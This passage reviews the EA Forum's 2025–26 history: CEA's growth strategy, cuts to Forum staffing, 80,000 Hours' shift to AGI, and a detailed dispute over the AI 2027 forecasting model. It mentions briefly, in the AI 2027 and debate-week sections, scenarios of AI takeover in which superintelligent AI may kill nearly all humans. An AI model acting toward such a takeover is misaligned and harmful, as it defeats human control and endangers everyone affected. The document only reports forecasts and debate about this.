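# The EA Forum in 2025: strategy for the AGI era and changes in funding

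## The Forum under CEA's 2025–26 strategy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with time and money, and acts on them. It took shape about fifteen years ago. Its members reach different conclusions about what to work on. Some fund health programmes in poor countries, some campaign against factory farming, and many now work on the risks of artificial intelligence. People in EA call these fields cause areas. Nobody leads the movement, but the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the closest thing it has to a head office. CEA runs the EA Global conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site.

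Anyone can write full posts, comments or "quick takes" (short informal posts) on the Forum. Readers vote on all of these, and an item's karma is the sum of its votes, with some readers' votes counting more than others'. A post with little karma soon drops off the front page.

EA grew steadily until November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major source of EA money and, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the face of the movement. A court later convicted him of fraud. Interest in EA declined over the next two years. The Forum's monthly users fell 35%, from 5,509 in November 2022 to 3,561 in November 2024, and applications to EA Global fell 42%, from 5,988 in 2022 to 3,460 in 2024.

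Over the same period, AI moved to the centre of the movement's attention. Much of the discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as a skilled human. AI safety is technical work to keep AI systems under control and acting as intended, and AI governance is work on the laws, rules and institutions around them. CEA's policy is "principles-first", meaning that it promotes EA's general principles rather than AI work in particular, and leaves the choice of cause area to the people who take up those principles. Zachary Robinson became CEA's chief executive in February 2024, and CEA's *Meet the team* lists him as a former chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of EA work. Robinson (2024) wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety". He repeated the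 point in November 2026, when he told a reporter that AI safety gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

### Two plans, ten weeks apart

Sarah Cheng became the Forum's interim lead in late August 2024 and spent some time working out whether CEA should fund it at all. She published her conclusions on 13 January 2025 in *What are we doing about the EA Forum?* (Cheng, 2025). Usage had fallen steadily since early 2023, though she acknowledged that it was still higher than in early 2022 and that the fall might only be correcting an anomaly. She was more concerned about the quality of discussion, because she did not think the Forum was producing enough of the kind that moves collective thinking forward. She thought her team had maintained the software but neglected the people writing on the Forum, and she wanted its members to see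 themselves more as community builders than as a tech team.

Her case for spending anything on the Forum starts from the assumption that EA's influence is good for the world. To increase that influence, EA has to grow and keep making intellectual progress. A central online space helps with both, mainly because it creates common knowledge (everyone has read the same argument and knows that the others have), which local meetings can hardly do. In a 2022 survey of the movement, 36% of highly engaged respondents said the online community was important in getting them involved. The Forum is the closest thing EA has to a central online space, and improving it is easier than building a new one. People find jobs and change their donations through the Forum, but they usually come because others are writing there, so the other benefits depend on a healthy community of writers.

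Cheng acknowledged that if the Forum, Reddit and Twitter all started today with no users, she would not be confident that the Forum was the right place to gather. But all three already have users, and given that, the argument for the Forum seems sound.

The new approach meant more time with authors, more Forum events and more writing workshops, but no mobile app and few repairs to secondary features. Readers disagreed about what a better community would look like. One, titotal, complained that the site was no fun because people downvote levity and posting there brings "a pressure to act like a robot". Joanna Michalska defended the seriousness by citing several online groups she had watched decline as the conversation gradually became more casual and the early contributors left. On Reddit, she wrote, a few people posting less careful material is enough, because the silent majority of casual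 readers votes it onto the front page. Her examples are anecdotes, but they describe a real hazard for any site that tries to recruit.

On 28 March Robinson and Howie (2025), in *Stewardship*, published CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026. "Stewardship" was their word for taking responsibility for the movement's growth, reputation and funding without claiming to own it. CEA had deliberately put growth aside in 2024, while it cut spending by $5.9 million (24%) and made more than 20 hires. Now it would pursue four aims:

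- Growth in the number of people engaged with EA. This was the cornerstone, and the first concerted attempt since FTX.
- A better public reputation. CEA thought the movement had let its critics define it, and that most people still knew too little about EA to have a settled opinion.
- More sources of money. EA depended heavily on Open Philanthropy and on Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funds.
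- A stronger CEA, with more staff and legal independence from Effective Ventures, the charity that housed it.

The strategy did not call for cutting back the Forum, and Robinson and Howie wrote that they did not intend to do away with it or with EA Global. But the strategy also committed CEA to optimising for EA as a whole rather than for each programme separately, so an engineer's week on the Forum now had to do more for EA than the same week spent on the newsletter or the main website. That comparison was a problem for the Forum because growth targets are easier to meet with work that brings in a measurable number of people within the year, and Cheng had argued in January that the Forum's value was slow, indirect and hard to measure.

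### From five staff to one and a half

CEA measures its staff commitment in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. In *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*, Cheng put the team at eight people in early 2023. She later said that staffing on the Forum was cut under her from about 5 FTE to about 2. The figure of 5 seems to date from around the time she took over, because her estimate was already 3.5 by January 2025. She then expected engineering to bring it back up to 4, but it fell to 3 in the spring, 2.5 in June, and a little over 1.5 in 2026.

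In her January post she guessed, with low confidence, that 3.5 was already below the number needed to sustain the site's value. She thought one person working on content could not follow every subject that matters to EA and also run the events and write the weekly digest.

Cheng's *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum* (2025) describes an exercise in which the team considered cheaper arrangements in the spring, without making a decision. The team could stop new engineering and only fix faults, which Cheng found plausible. It could also let the Forum become a bulletin board where organisations post news, or close it and send everyone to Reddit. She called the last two options very unlikely and said they risked a huge loss to save about three salaries.

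Cheng worried about the bulletin board option, believing that a neglected forum turns into one without anybody choosing it. Organisations always have announcements to make, but announcements attract few comments. As they fill the front page, readers stop thinking of the site as a place to talk, the strong writers leave, and the share of announcements rises again. Some commenters doubted this. One commenter could imagine plenty of people continuing to post research and discuss EA even if the team stopped looking after the site's content, and another pointed out that a cap on announcements would take little work to build.

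A former member of the Online Team, the CEA group that runs the Forum, argued that the team was the custodian of something the whole community had built, and that nobody else could take over the site even if the team stopped working on it. The former member said that if CEA's priorities might pull the team away, it should start arranging a responsible handover. Cheng replied that nobody at CEA wanted to close the Forum or cut moderation. She also said that her team could broadly do only work that fitted CEA's strategy, and that its engineers might do more good on EA Funds, the grantmaking funds CEA was then absorbing.

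In *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, Cheng reported that usage had been stable since January, after falling throughout 2024. The team had let users run their own polls and save draft comments, and had changed the prompt for karma votes from asking whether users liked a post to "Is this a valuable contribution?" It also kept running events. *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?* (2026) lists two Draft Amnesty Weeks (for posts their authors would otherwise never finish), a debate week on extinction risk against the quality of the future, and an essay competition on longtermism, the view that the long-run future matters greatly. But Cheng still worried that further cuts risked losing most of the Forum's value.

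### What the growth figures count

CEA published its 2025 results early in 2026. It sorted people into levels of engagement by what they did over a year. Viewing three pages of the main website put someone on the lowest level, and attending EA Global put them two levels higher. CEA counted each person once per level and included people on higher levels in the lower ones. The number of people exploring EA rose from 47,000 to 58,000, the number engaging repeatedly from about 8,000 to 10,000, and the number starting to act on EA's principles from 3,900 to 4,900. CEA rounded this growth to 20–25%, against a target of 7.5–10% at each level. A separate count of past participants now in recognisably high-impact jobs rose from about 2,250 to 2,700.

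The Forum hardly moved.

| What CEA counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors viewing three or more pages of effectivealtruism.org | 31,000 | 40,208 | +30% |
| Newsletter subscribers who clicked a link | 12,354 | 14,535 | +18% |
| People at virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |
| People at EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| People at EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| Forum users who logged in | 11,318 | 11,419 | +1% |
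| Forum users who read 20 or more posts and wrote a post or comment | 1,809 | 1,798 | −1% |

These figures cover people who used CEA's own programmes, and CEA did not present them as a census of the movement. Some of the growth came from CEA running more events. It held nine EA Summits, up from three, while average attendance fell from about 136 to 122. The lowest level depends heavily on the website, which gained about 9,200 three-page visitors while the whole level gained about 11,000 people. Both numbers overlap with others, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much growth came from elsewhere. CEA also relaunched the website in 2025, and a redesign can lead people to view more pages without making them more interested in EA.

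The growth does not appear to come from higher spending, since CEA's spending rose only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, to $20.5 million. So many increases at once most likely reflect a real turnaround after two years of moderate decline, though 20–25% may overstate its size.

The Forum rows show only that nearly as many people took part as the year before, with a much smaller staff. They don't measure whether those people had anything worth saying, which was Cheng's complaint in January. If ten weak writers replaced ten of the best, the count of active contributors would stay the same. It is also hard to tell why usage levelled off around October 2024, a few weeks after Cheng changed the team's approach and before most of the cuts. The community building may have worked, or the contraction after FTX may have ended, as the similar fall in conference applications would suggest. Cheng was surprised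 at how little the team's technical work had affected engagement, including changes that had seemed sure to increase it.

CEA achieved less on its other aims. It planned to go from one communications employee to seven but ended the year with three, after five hires and three departures. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in early 2025 that people who had heard of EA mostly viewed it favourably, about the same as a year before. CEA did not claim credit for this. CEA was also still part of Effective Ventures. Its core staff grew from 42 to 66 while the Forum was shrinking.

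### Six dollars an hour

Cheng's June update gave enough figures for a reader to work out what the Forum costs to use. The Online Team had a budget of about $1.3 million for 6 FTE, of which 2.5 went to the Forum. People were spending about 240 hours a day on the site. So:

$1.3 million × 2.5/6 ≈ $542,000 a year ≈ $1,483 a day

$1,483 ÷ 240 hours ≈ $6.2 per hour of engagement

The commenter who did this calculation suspected that people would use the Forum much less if they had to pay that price themselves, and inferred from this that the last dollar spent on the site did more harm than good and that CEA should cut staff time further. The commenter also estimated that an introductory EA course had cost $4.75 per hour of engagement.

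The comparison with the course is less reliable than it appears, because it values the time of the people running the course at $30 an hour, whereas the Forum's share of the budget works out at over $200,000 per full-time staff position, or more than $100 an hour. At the Forum's rate, the course would cost about $17 per hour of engagement.

Another user objected to measuring the Forum's value by what readers would pay for the pleasure of reading it. He argued that readers are trying to do good for others, so what matters is how much an hour of reading improves their later work. To estimate this for himself, he assumed that his career was worth at least $10 million to the world over 40 years, or $1 million for the last four years, and that the Forum had raised the value of those four years by 20%, or $200,000. He had spent about 500 hours reading it, which gives $400 an hour, about 65 times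 the cost.

The first commenter replied that this only restates the test. A reader who cares about impact can still ask whether an hour on the Forum does more good than the next best use of that hour plus a $6 donation to the best charity they know.

The second user is right about what to measure, but the $400 is weak evidence because the 20% is one enthusiast's guess about himself, and he is not a typical visitor. CEA needed to predict the effect of the next hire or cut. An average cost per hour is useful for that only if hours rise and fall with staffing, and they don't seem to have. The team lost roughly another full-time post over the following year, and in April 2026 the user Vasco Grilo found no clear trend in engagement time over about two years. On the same budget per head, that would bring the cost below $4 an hour, which seems to justify the cuts if hours are the right measure.

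### After growth

Some users thought the Forum was in decline. In April 2026, Birnbaum called it "super dead" in *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes* (2025), a running thread of short posts. Others in the thread thought that writers had moved to Substack, the newsletter platform. James Herbert suggested that because people usually know EA for a year or two before they start posting, the poor recruitment of 2023 and 2024 would only now be affecting the Forum. If so, accounts less than a year old should have lost more of their share of activity than older accounts, but nobody in the thread produced the figures. If Herbert is right, the people CEA brought in during 2025 should start posting around 2027. Toby Tremlett, who ran the Forum's content, rejected Birnbaum's diagnosis but reported that the average karma readers gave to comments had fallen by more than the smaller user base could explain.

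Cheng left CEA that summer for 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on high-impact careers, and in July she wrote a frank account of her time at CEA. She was proud that her team had met every growth goal it set for 2025, but she thought growth was the wrong goal to plan the Forum around. In her view, tending a community conflicts with raising its numbers by some percentage each year. For example, she wanted the Forum to have a feature for rejecting weak posts, as LessWrong, a neighbouring discussion site, already did, even though it would reduce the number of people posting in the short run. She had also found that drama drove the most engagement and produced the worst comment sections.

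This reflected Cheng's disagreement with the strategy itself. She divides EA into figuring out how to do the most good and putting the answer into practice. In her view, recruiting people serves the second part and makes sense if the first is going well, but she was not convinced that it was. She expected CEA's strategy from 2027 to give the first part more attention. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, had also criticised the focus on growth in 2025.

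Tremlett took over the Forum and its moderation, with more freedom but fewer staff than Cheng had in 2025. The two had already spent that year working towards a Forum organised around ideas. CEA measures its success with talented people by the careers they go into, a measure Cheng thought was a poor fit for a discussion site. According to Tremlett, the 2026 programme included a debate week on AGI and animals, a policy on the use of AI in writing posts, and a competition for critiques of "cluelessness", the problem of acting well when one cannot foresee the long-run effects.

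The largest change came on 28 July, when Tremlett (2026), in *The Featured Page*, introduced a homepage of posts chosen by moderators, initially by Tremlett himself. To qualify, a post must be readable and honest and contain something that could change how an impartial altruist uses money or a career. Job notices, announcements and nearly all posts about the EA community are excluded. The old front page remains one click away. Tremlett expected a wave of mediocre writing, partly from AI and partly from CEA's success at recruitment, and picking out the best posts takes less work than removing the rest. He also wanted to keep the senior decision-makers whom other authors hope to reach, some of whom had asked for a more selective Forum.

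Most posts that pass 100 karma go onto the page automatically, as a check on the moderators' blind spots. Nick Laing, a frequent commenter, objected that posts the moderators pass over get fewer readers and so are less likely to reach 100. Another user feared an echo chamber in which popular posts get all the attention. Laing's objection is the more awkward one because it means the moderators' choices weaken the check on them, though Tremlett can lower the threshold if it proves too high.

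Tremlett kept the page after the trial and began collecting ideas for a second version. The team's best guess is that it should measure how many minds the Forum changes instead of growth, but it hasn't yet decided how to count them.

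## Changing careers for AGI: 80,000 Hours and the dispute over AI 2027

For many people, the 80,000 Hours website was the way into effective altruism. On 20 March 2025, eight days before CEA published its growth strategy, the careers organisation announced that it would put its effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It gave its reasons in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. It thought AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Few people were working on the risks, and laws and norms were not yet in place. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the ranking did not change. What changed was how its staff would spend their time:

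- They would do more research on AI risk, publish more about it, and do more headhunting for AI roles.
- They would do little or no research on careers in other cause areas, and less to build the EA community.
- Old articles would stay online with less promotion. The job board would keep listing non-AI roles but set a higher bar for them, and the existing career guide would still come out as a book.

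80,000 Hours judged new work by how much it would help AI go better, which left room for subjects, such as pandemics, where AI increases the danger. It called the change a bet that might fail, and it still did not think everyone should work on AI. It referred people with other interests to two smaller advice services, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, and to CEA, which was keeping its principles-first policy.

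### One brand or two

A commenter, Rocky, was excited about the new direction but wanted it to have a new name. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building trust, search rankings and a recognisable brand, and Rocky did not think smaller projects could replace those in the short term. Rocky also argued that the shift might be a mistake even for someone who cares only about AGI, because if AGI is five years away, the world needs people in nuclear security and biosecurity doing their best work now, including people who don't expect AGI that soon.

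A member of staff replied that the real decision was what to do with 80,000 Hours' existing staff and website. The website did not convey the urgency they felt, and they wanted to be honest about their views. A separate site remained possible. Others in the thread added that a new site would need years to find an audience. That argument is good if AGI may arrive by 2030, but weaker if AGI is twenty years away, because there would be time to build a second site while keeping the first one as it was.

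Staff largely conceded the loss of a route into other causes. One called it "definitely a hit" but thought it worth taking, partly because AI risk no longer seems abstract to newcomers. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, BiologyTranslated (2025), a young newcomer, described taking such a route. They had found the site's list of global problems, started reading, and moved from clinical medicine towards work on pandemics. BiologyTranslated asked for advance warning of changes like this pivot so that other organisations could prepare to fill the gap. One commenter preferred the bluntness of the announcement, because EA institutions had steered people towards AI for years without saying so plainly. BiologyTranslated partly accepted this.

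Another commenter asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' credibility if AI became impressive but levelled off before it was transformative. Staff answered that this would reduce their impact but be better for the world. They planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and to revisit their priorities after 2025, but in the announcement they gave no date or result that would make them reverse the strategy. The premise that AGI is "plausible by 2030" is also hard to test early, since slow progress in 2026 or 2027 would weaken it without refuting it.

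### How the AI 2027 model works

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Whether it then kills everyone depends on what governments do. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. By publication none of the authors had 2027 as their median, though all thought it a serious possibility.

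Forum users argued over one supplement to AI 2027, which estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of its two methods uses data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks and found that the time they took strongly predicts whether an AI will succeed. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR usually reports the 50% horizon, but the AI 2027 model uses the 80% horizon. METR found that horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months in 2024–25.

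The model starts in 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. It extends the trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put that horizon at 10 years, and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic put it at 1.5 months. The model then adds some time for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortens the whole period to account for AI helping with the research. It gives about 40% of the weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and roughly another 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

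If the first doubling takes T, infinitely many of these shrinking doublings fit into a finite time:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, before the end of 2029. After t months it stands at 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.6. Leaving out the help from AI in research, the two curves compare as follows (at 2,000 working hours a year):

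| Doublings | Time horizon | Months, each doubling 10% quicker | Months, every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 hours | 15.5 | 18 |
| 10 | about 1.5 months | 29.3 | 45 |
| 16 | about 8 years | 36.7 | 72 |
| 50 | about 140 billion years | 44.8 | 225 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's, but going from one to the other takes under eight months on the superexponential curve, compared with more than two years on the exponential curve.

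### titotal's critique

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the write-up and the code. titotal is a computational physicist and does not claim to be an expert on AI. The post appeared on 19 June and reached 286 karma.

One complaint was that the starting point hardly matters on this curve. A Reddit user had cut the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most common arrival date in the simulations was still mid-2026. This is because a horizon 60 billion times shorter needs only 36 more doublings, which on the curve above delay Jurkovic's threshold by about 15 months. But the median moved to 2035, presumably because simulations on the other curves took far longer. So the complaint applies mainly to the superexponential simulations, though these produce many of the early dates.

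titotal also thought the reasons for choosing this curve were weak. AI 2027's authors had offered four:

- The gap between finishing a model and releasing it had shrunk. titotal showed that correcting for this makes recent progress look slower, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument.
- Going from one-week to one-year tasks may need fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. The arithmetic matches the model (six doublings at 10% each roughly halve the doubling time), but nobody had measured the difficulty. titotal doubted it for AI in particular, because training data contains far more examples of short tasks.
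- METR had measured faster doubling in 2024–25. A one-off shift to a faster exponential would explain this equally well.
- A superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon. The authors themselves were unsure that this followed from METR's definition.

The model also fit past data poorly. It assumes that research speeds up as AI improves. When titotal ran that part backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was 3–30%. titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a few months. Because 11 points are too few to show which curve is right, the forecast depends on which one the forecaster finds natural.

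The forecasters preferred their second method, which adds a benchmark of research engineering and a series of further obstacles. titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had set by judgement, not the curve they had fitted to the benchmark. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word because the write-up did list those dates. Lifland confirmed that a widely shared graph of the superexponential trend did not come from the model.

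Titotal was most bothered that people were "basing life decisions" on a toy model that looked like rigorous research, and advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. 80,000 Hours had announced its change before AI 2027 came out and assumed only that AGI by 2030 was plausible, so a fault in the AI 2027 model does not undo its reasoning.

### Lifland's reply

Lifland replied within hours on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the errors and promised to correct the graph, but they did not accept the main conclusion. Lifland considered the model the least bad available and thought forecasters have to estimate important factors even without data. He first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their median, but later edited this to say it might.

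Lifland had already built a new version, which put the medians at 2029 and 2030 and still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. It treated the 10% figure as uncertain and started the acceleration later in many simulations. titotal found the delayed start even stranger. Lifland defended it because he thought the argument for acceleration was stronger for very long tasks, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten. Without any built-in acceleration, he said, the chance for 2027 fell significantly but stayed above 10%.

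A reader on LessWrong objected that a model whose settings come from its authors' intuitions mainly provides evidence about those intuitions. The intuitions might deserve some weight, since the authors had a good record, but they should be weighed differently from a measured trend. Lifland agreed that the number of free settings was a reason to distrust the forecast, but said the modelling had changed his own views and Kokotajlo's, which had moved later, to 2028. The LessWrong reader seems right about the kind of evidence the model provides, and Lifland largely conceded the point.

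### Acting on a flawed forecast

A Forum user who works on AI governance accepted nearly all of titotal's technical points but rejected the practical advice. The user argued that most people do nothing about AI, and that staying in one's job is also a bet on some model of the future, usually an unstated one. The steps people had taken in response to AI 2027, such as saving less or putting off having children for a few years, seemed to the user like reasonable hedges. The user added that in governance there may be no plan that works for every timeline. Someone who expects AGI in three years should try to influence the current administration, while someone who expects it in thirty should build expertise, and a compromise may do badly in both cases.

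Lifland's figures show how much the dispute over the curve matters for such a choice. Suppose one plan is useful only if superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027, and another only if they don't. At a 40% chance, the first plan is the better bet if its success would do more than 1.5 times as much good as the second's. At 10%, it would have to do more than 9 times as much. People who think it would do 20 times as much, as many in AI safety might, can ignore the dispute, but for someone who thinks it would do 3 or 4 times as much, the shape of the curve could determine which plan to choose.

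The governance user's argument therefore applies to hedges that require little sacrifice and to decisions with very lopsided stakes. It is weaker for a student deciding whether to leave university, because leaving is a substantial sacrifice and the probability matters.

### The forecasts in late 2026

An early test came in August 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) reported that METR had measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Another user noted that the superexponential line on AI 2027's graph reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, and called the result strong evidence against the model. The result was strong evidence against the graph, but the model's central curve is slower. It takes more than 15 months to reach 4 hours, so even starting in January 2025 it would get there only in spring 2026. Because readers were testing the wrong line, titotal's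 complaint about the graph is substantive.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75%. Their forecasts moved in both directions. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", a slightly weaker milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

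In August 2026 the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists "huge weaknesses" in the method, including that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need and that people disagree about how superexponential the trend should be, which vastly changes the results. These are close to titotal's objections. The new preferred method tracks how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the current speed-up is 2 times, that the required speed-up is 20 times, and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives spring 2028. With his lower bound for the current speed-up, 1.04 times, the same calculation gives 2030. The forecast still depends on judgement, but the projection no longer runs to infinity.

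Three months later the forecast dates changed again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR's researchers were very unsure how to interpret it. Mainly because of this report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in their August model, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

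On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, and put the doubling time before the update at four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put it at 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models since 2023. Both figures are well below seven months, so titotal's example curve extending the seven-month trend, which reaches the two thresholds in 2031 and 2035, now looks too slow. But they do not support the superexponential curve either, which should have been doubling about every 2.5 months by November 2026. Steady doubling every four months or so is closer to another of titotal's examples,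 a "new normal" in which the fast exponential growth of 2024–25 continues, reaching Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029. The comparison is rough, because METR's headline figures are for 50% success and depend on the period measured.

The doubling time seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AIs to test whether some doublings of task length are easier than others. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose almost steadily with each doubling.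 Some of the acceleration in 2024–25 may therefore have come from models passing through that range, and the data show no general tendency for doublings to become easier as tasks get longer. Lifland's argument concerned tasks of months and years, which these data don't cover.

Longer horizons on METR's tasks also do not translate directly into research ability. For the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the AI 2027 curve with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the task length on the curve was more than 100 times what AI was managing in those companies' own work, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

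titotal's case against the model has therefore held up well. The authors have demoted its main input, and their later model was badly surprised by the evidence that brought them back to 2027. But titotal never showed that 2027 was wrong, and by late 2026 it looked more likely than it had when the critique appeared. The scenario's own date for the superhuman coder is March 2027.

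## What effective altruism should become: the strategy posts

If AGI is only a few years away, a movement that spreads its effort over global health, farm animals and pandemics needs either a reason to carry on as before or a plan for changing. Forum users argued about this throughout 2025. When the Forum team reviewed the year, it asked users which of the posts they had upvoted now seemed most valuable, and it published the top ten in *Your most valuable posts of 2025*. Six of the ten concern AI or the direction of EA:

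- *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*
- *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*
- *The Game Board has been Flipped*
- *Politics is an EA blindspot*
- *Stop calling them labs*
- the *Better Futures* series

The other four are about wild animals, living in one of EA's hub cities and then leaving, arguments from historical social movements, and how much priority to give to work. People could choose only from posts they had already upvoted, so the vote favours posts that were popular at the time. The Forum also covered many subjects besides AI. Matt Brooks, who collected its posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, found that "nematode" was a more popular keyword than "existential risk" in July 2025, when some users were trying to work out how much the welfare of soil worms matters.

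### Working on AI without EA

*The Game Board has been Flipped* (Lintz, 2025), the earliest of the six posts, came out in January. It listed seven recent changes, including shorter timelines, Donald Trump's return to the presidency and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had nearly caught up with its American rivals using less computing power. Lintz thought these changes had made many plans for AI governance obsolete. He recommended giving lower priority to plans that need several years to produce results, and having more people write for the public, draft policies that Trump's side could support, or take jobs at the leading AI companies. He also remarked that self-preservation is now enough reason to work on preventing an AI catastrophe, even without any goodwill towards humanity. If so, AI safety can recruit people without first interesting them in EA's ethics.

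Matt Reardon thought that much of the movement was already acting as if this were true. In May, *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (Reardon, 2025) described a "tidal wave" of people who had once called themselves effective altruists and now said only that they worked on AI safety. He didn't object to people dropping the label when it got in the way of alliances, but he worried that they would start to treat AI safety as the goal itself and stop asking which parts of it do the most good. He saw the change of focus at 80,000 Hours as the clearest example. He also described a partly fictionalised retreat where three or four of the 25 people were vegetarian. Before 2023, he would have expected about 70%.

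Reardon's main argument is that AI safety organisations may never use the influence they build up. They gain credibility by working on modest, conventional questions and plan to use it later, when there is something important to do about existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a permanently ruined future). He compared them to politicians who compromise for decades and never get round to what they entered politics for. A commenter listed three ways this could happen: an organisation may wait too long to use its influence, its values may erode with each compromise, or its staff may pursue status, which in EA circles comes from reducing existential risk but elsewhere comes from better products and fashionable issues. The commenter guessed that status was the most common cause.

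Reardon's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he thought EA had not yet reached a crisis. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would be hard for outsiders to detect, because an organisation saving its influence for later behaves much like one that has forgotten why it wanted influence.

### Surviving or flourishing

People who agree to work on AI can still disagree about what they want to achieve. From 17 to 23 March, Forum users debated whether extra effort does more good by making our extinction less likely or by improving the futures in which we survive. Tremlett (2025) explained in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week* that people in EA now seldom talked about longtermism, because the case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on it. But if nobody discusses longtermism, projects that aim to make the long-run future better, rather than just ensure that there is one, go undiscussed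 too.

The definitions complicated the vote. "Our" extinction meant the end of intelligent life originating on Earth, so a future in which AIs killed every human and went on to live good lives would count as survival. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance that an AI takeover would kill nearly all humans, so his vote depended on how the definition treated a takeover that left people alive. Another user, Dan Keys, noted that preventing a takeover might be the best way to pursue both aims, just as avoiding a serious car crash protects you from both death and injury.

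Manheim (2025), in *...but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argued that improving the long-run future is much harder than reducing existential risk, because its possible paths are complex, evidence is scarce, and interventions that would reliably help are hard to identify. A post tagged *Existential Choices Debate Week* on the EA Forum reported that people kept asking what anyone could actually do. In August, MacAskill took up the aim of improving the long-run future in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on aiming for flourishing and not just survival. The last essay makes part of the case for the areas of work he proposed in October.

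### Koehler's case for EA

Arden Koehler runs the website at 80,000 Hours, so her views on EA affected how an organisation now focused on AGI presented the movement. On 25 September, Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, gave a personal argument for continuing to teach EA's ideas and send people to its community. It has four steps:

1. Nobody has a reliable method for making AGI go well. People in the field are still testing ideas, so they need to reason for themselves and change course often, especially if AI progress speeds up.
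2. They also need to reason explicitly about morality. Advanced AI will raise questions on which common sense gives little guidance, such as what rights AIs should have. AI also attracts money, power and hype, and a moral community can help its members resist these by rewarding them for doing the right thing.
3. EA trains people to do both. It treats the question of how to do good as permanently open, and it has produced new moral ideas, including longtermism and concern for invertebrates.
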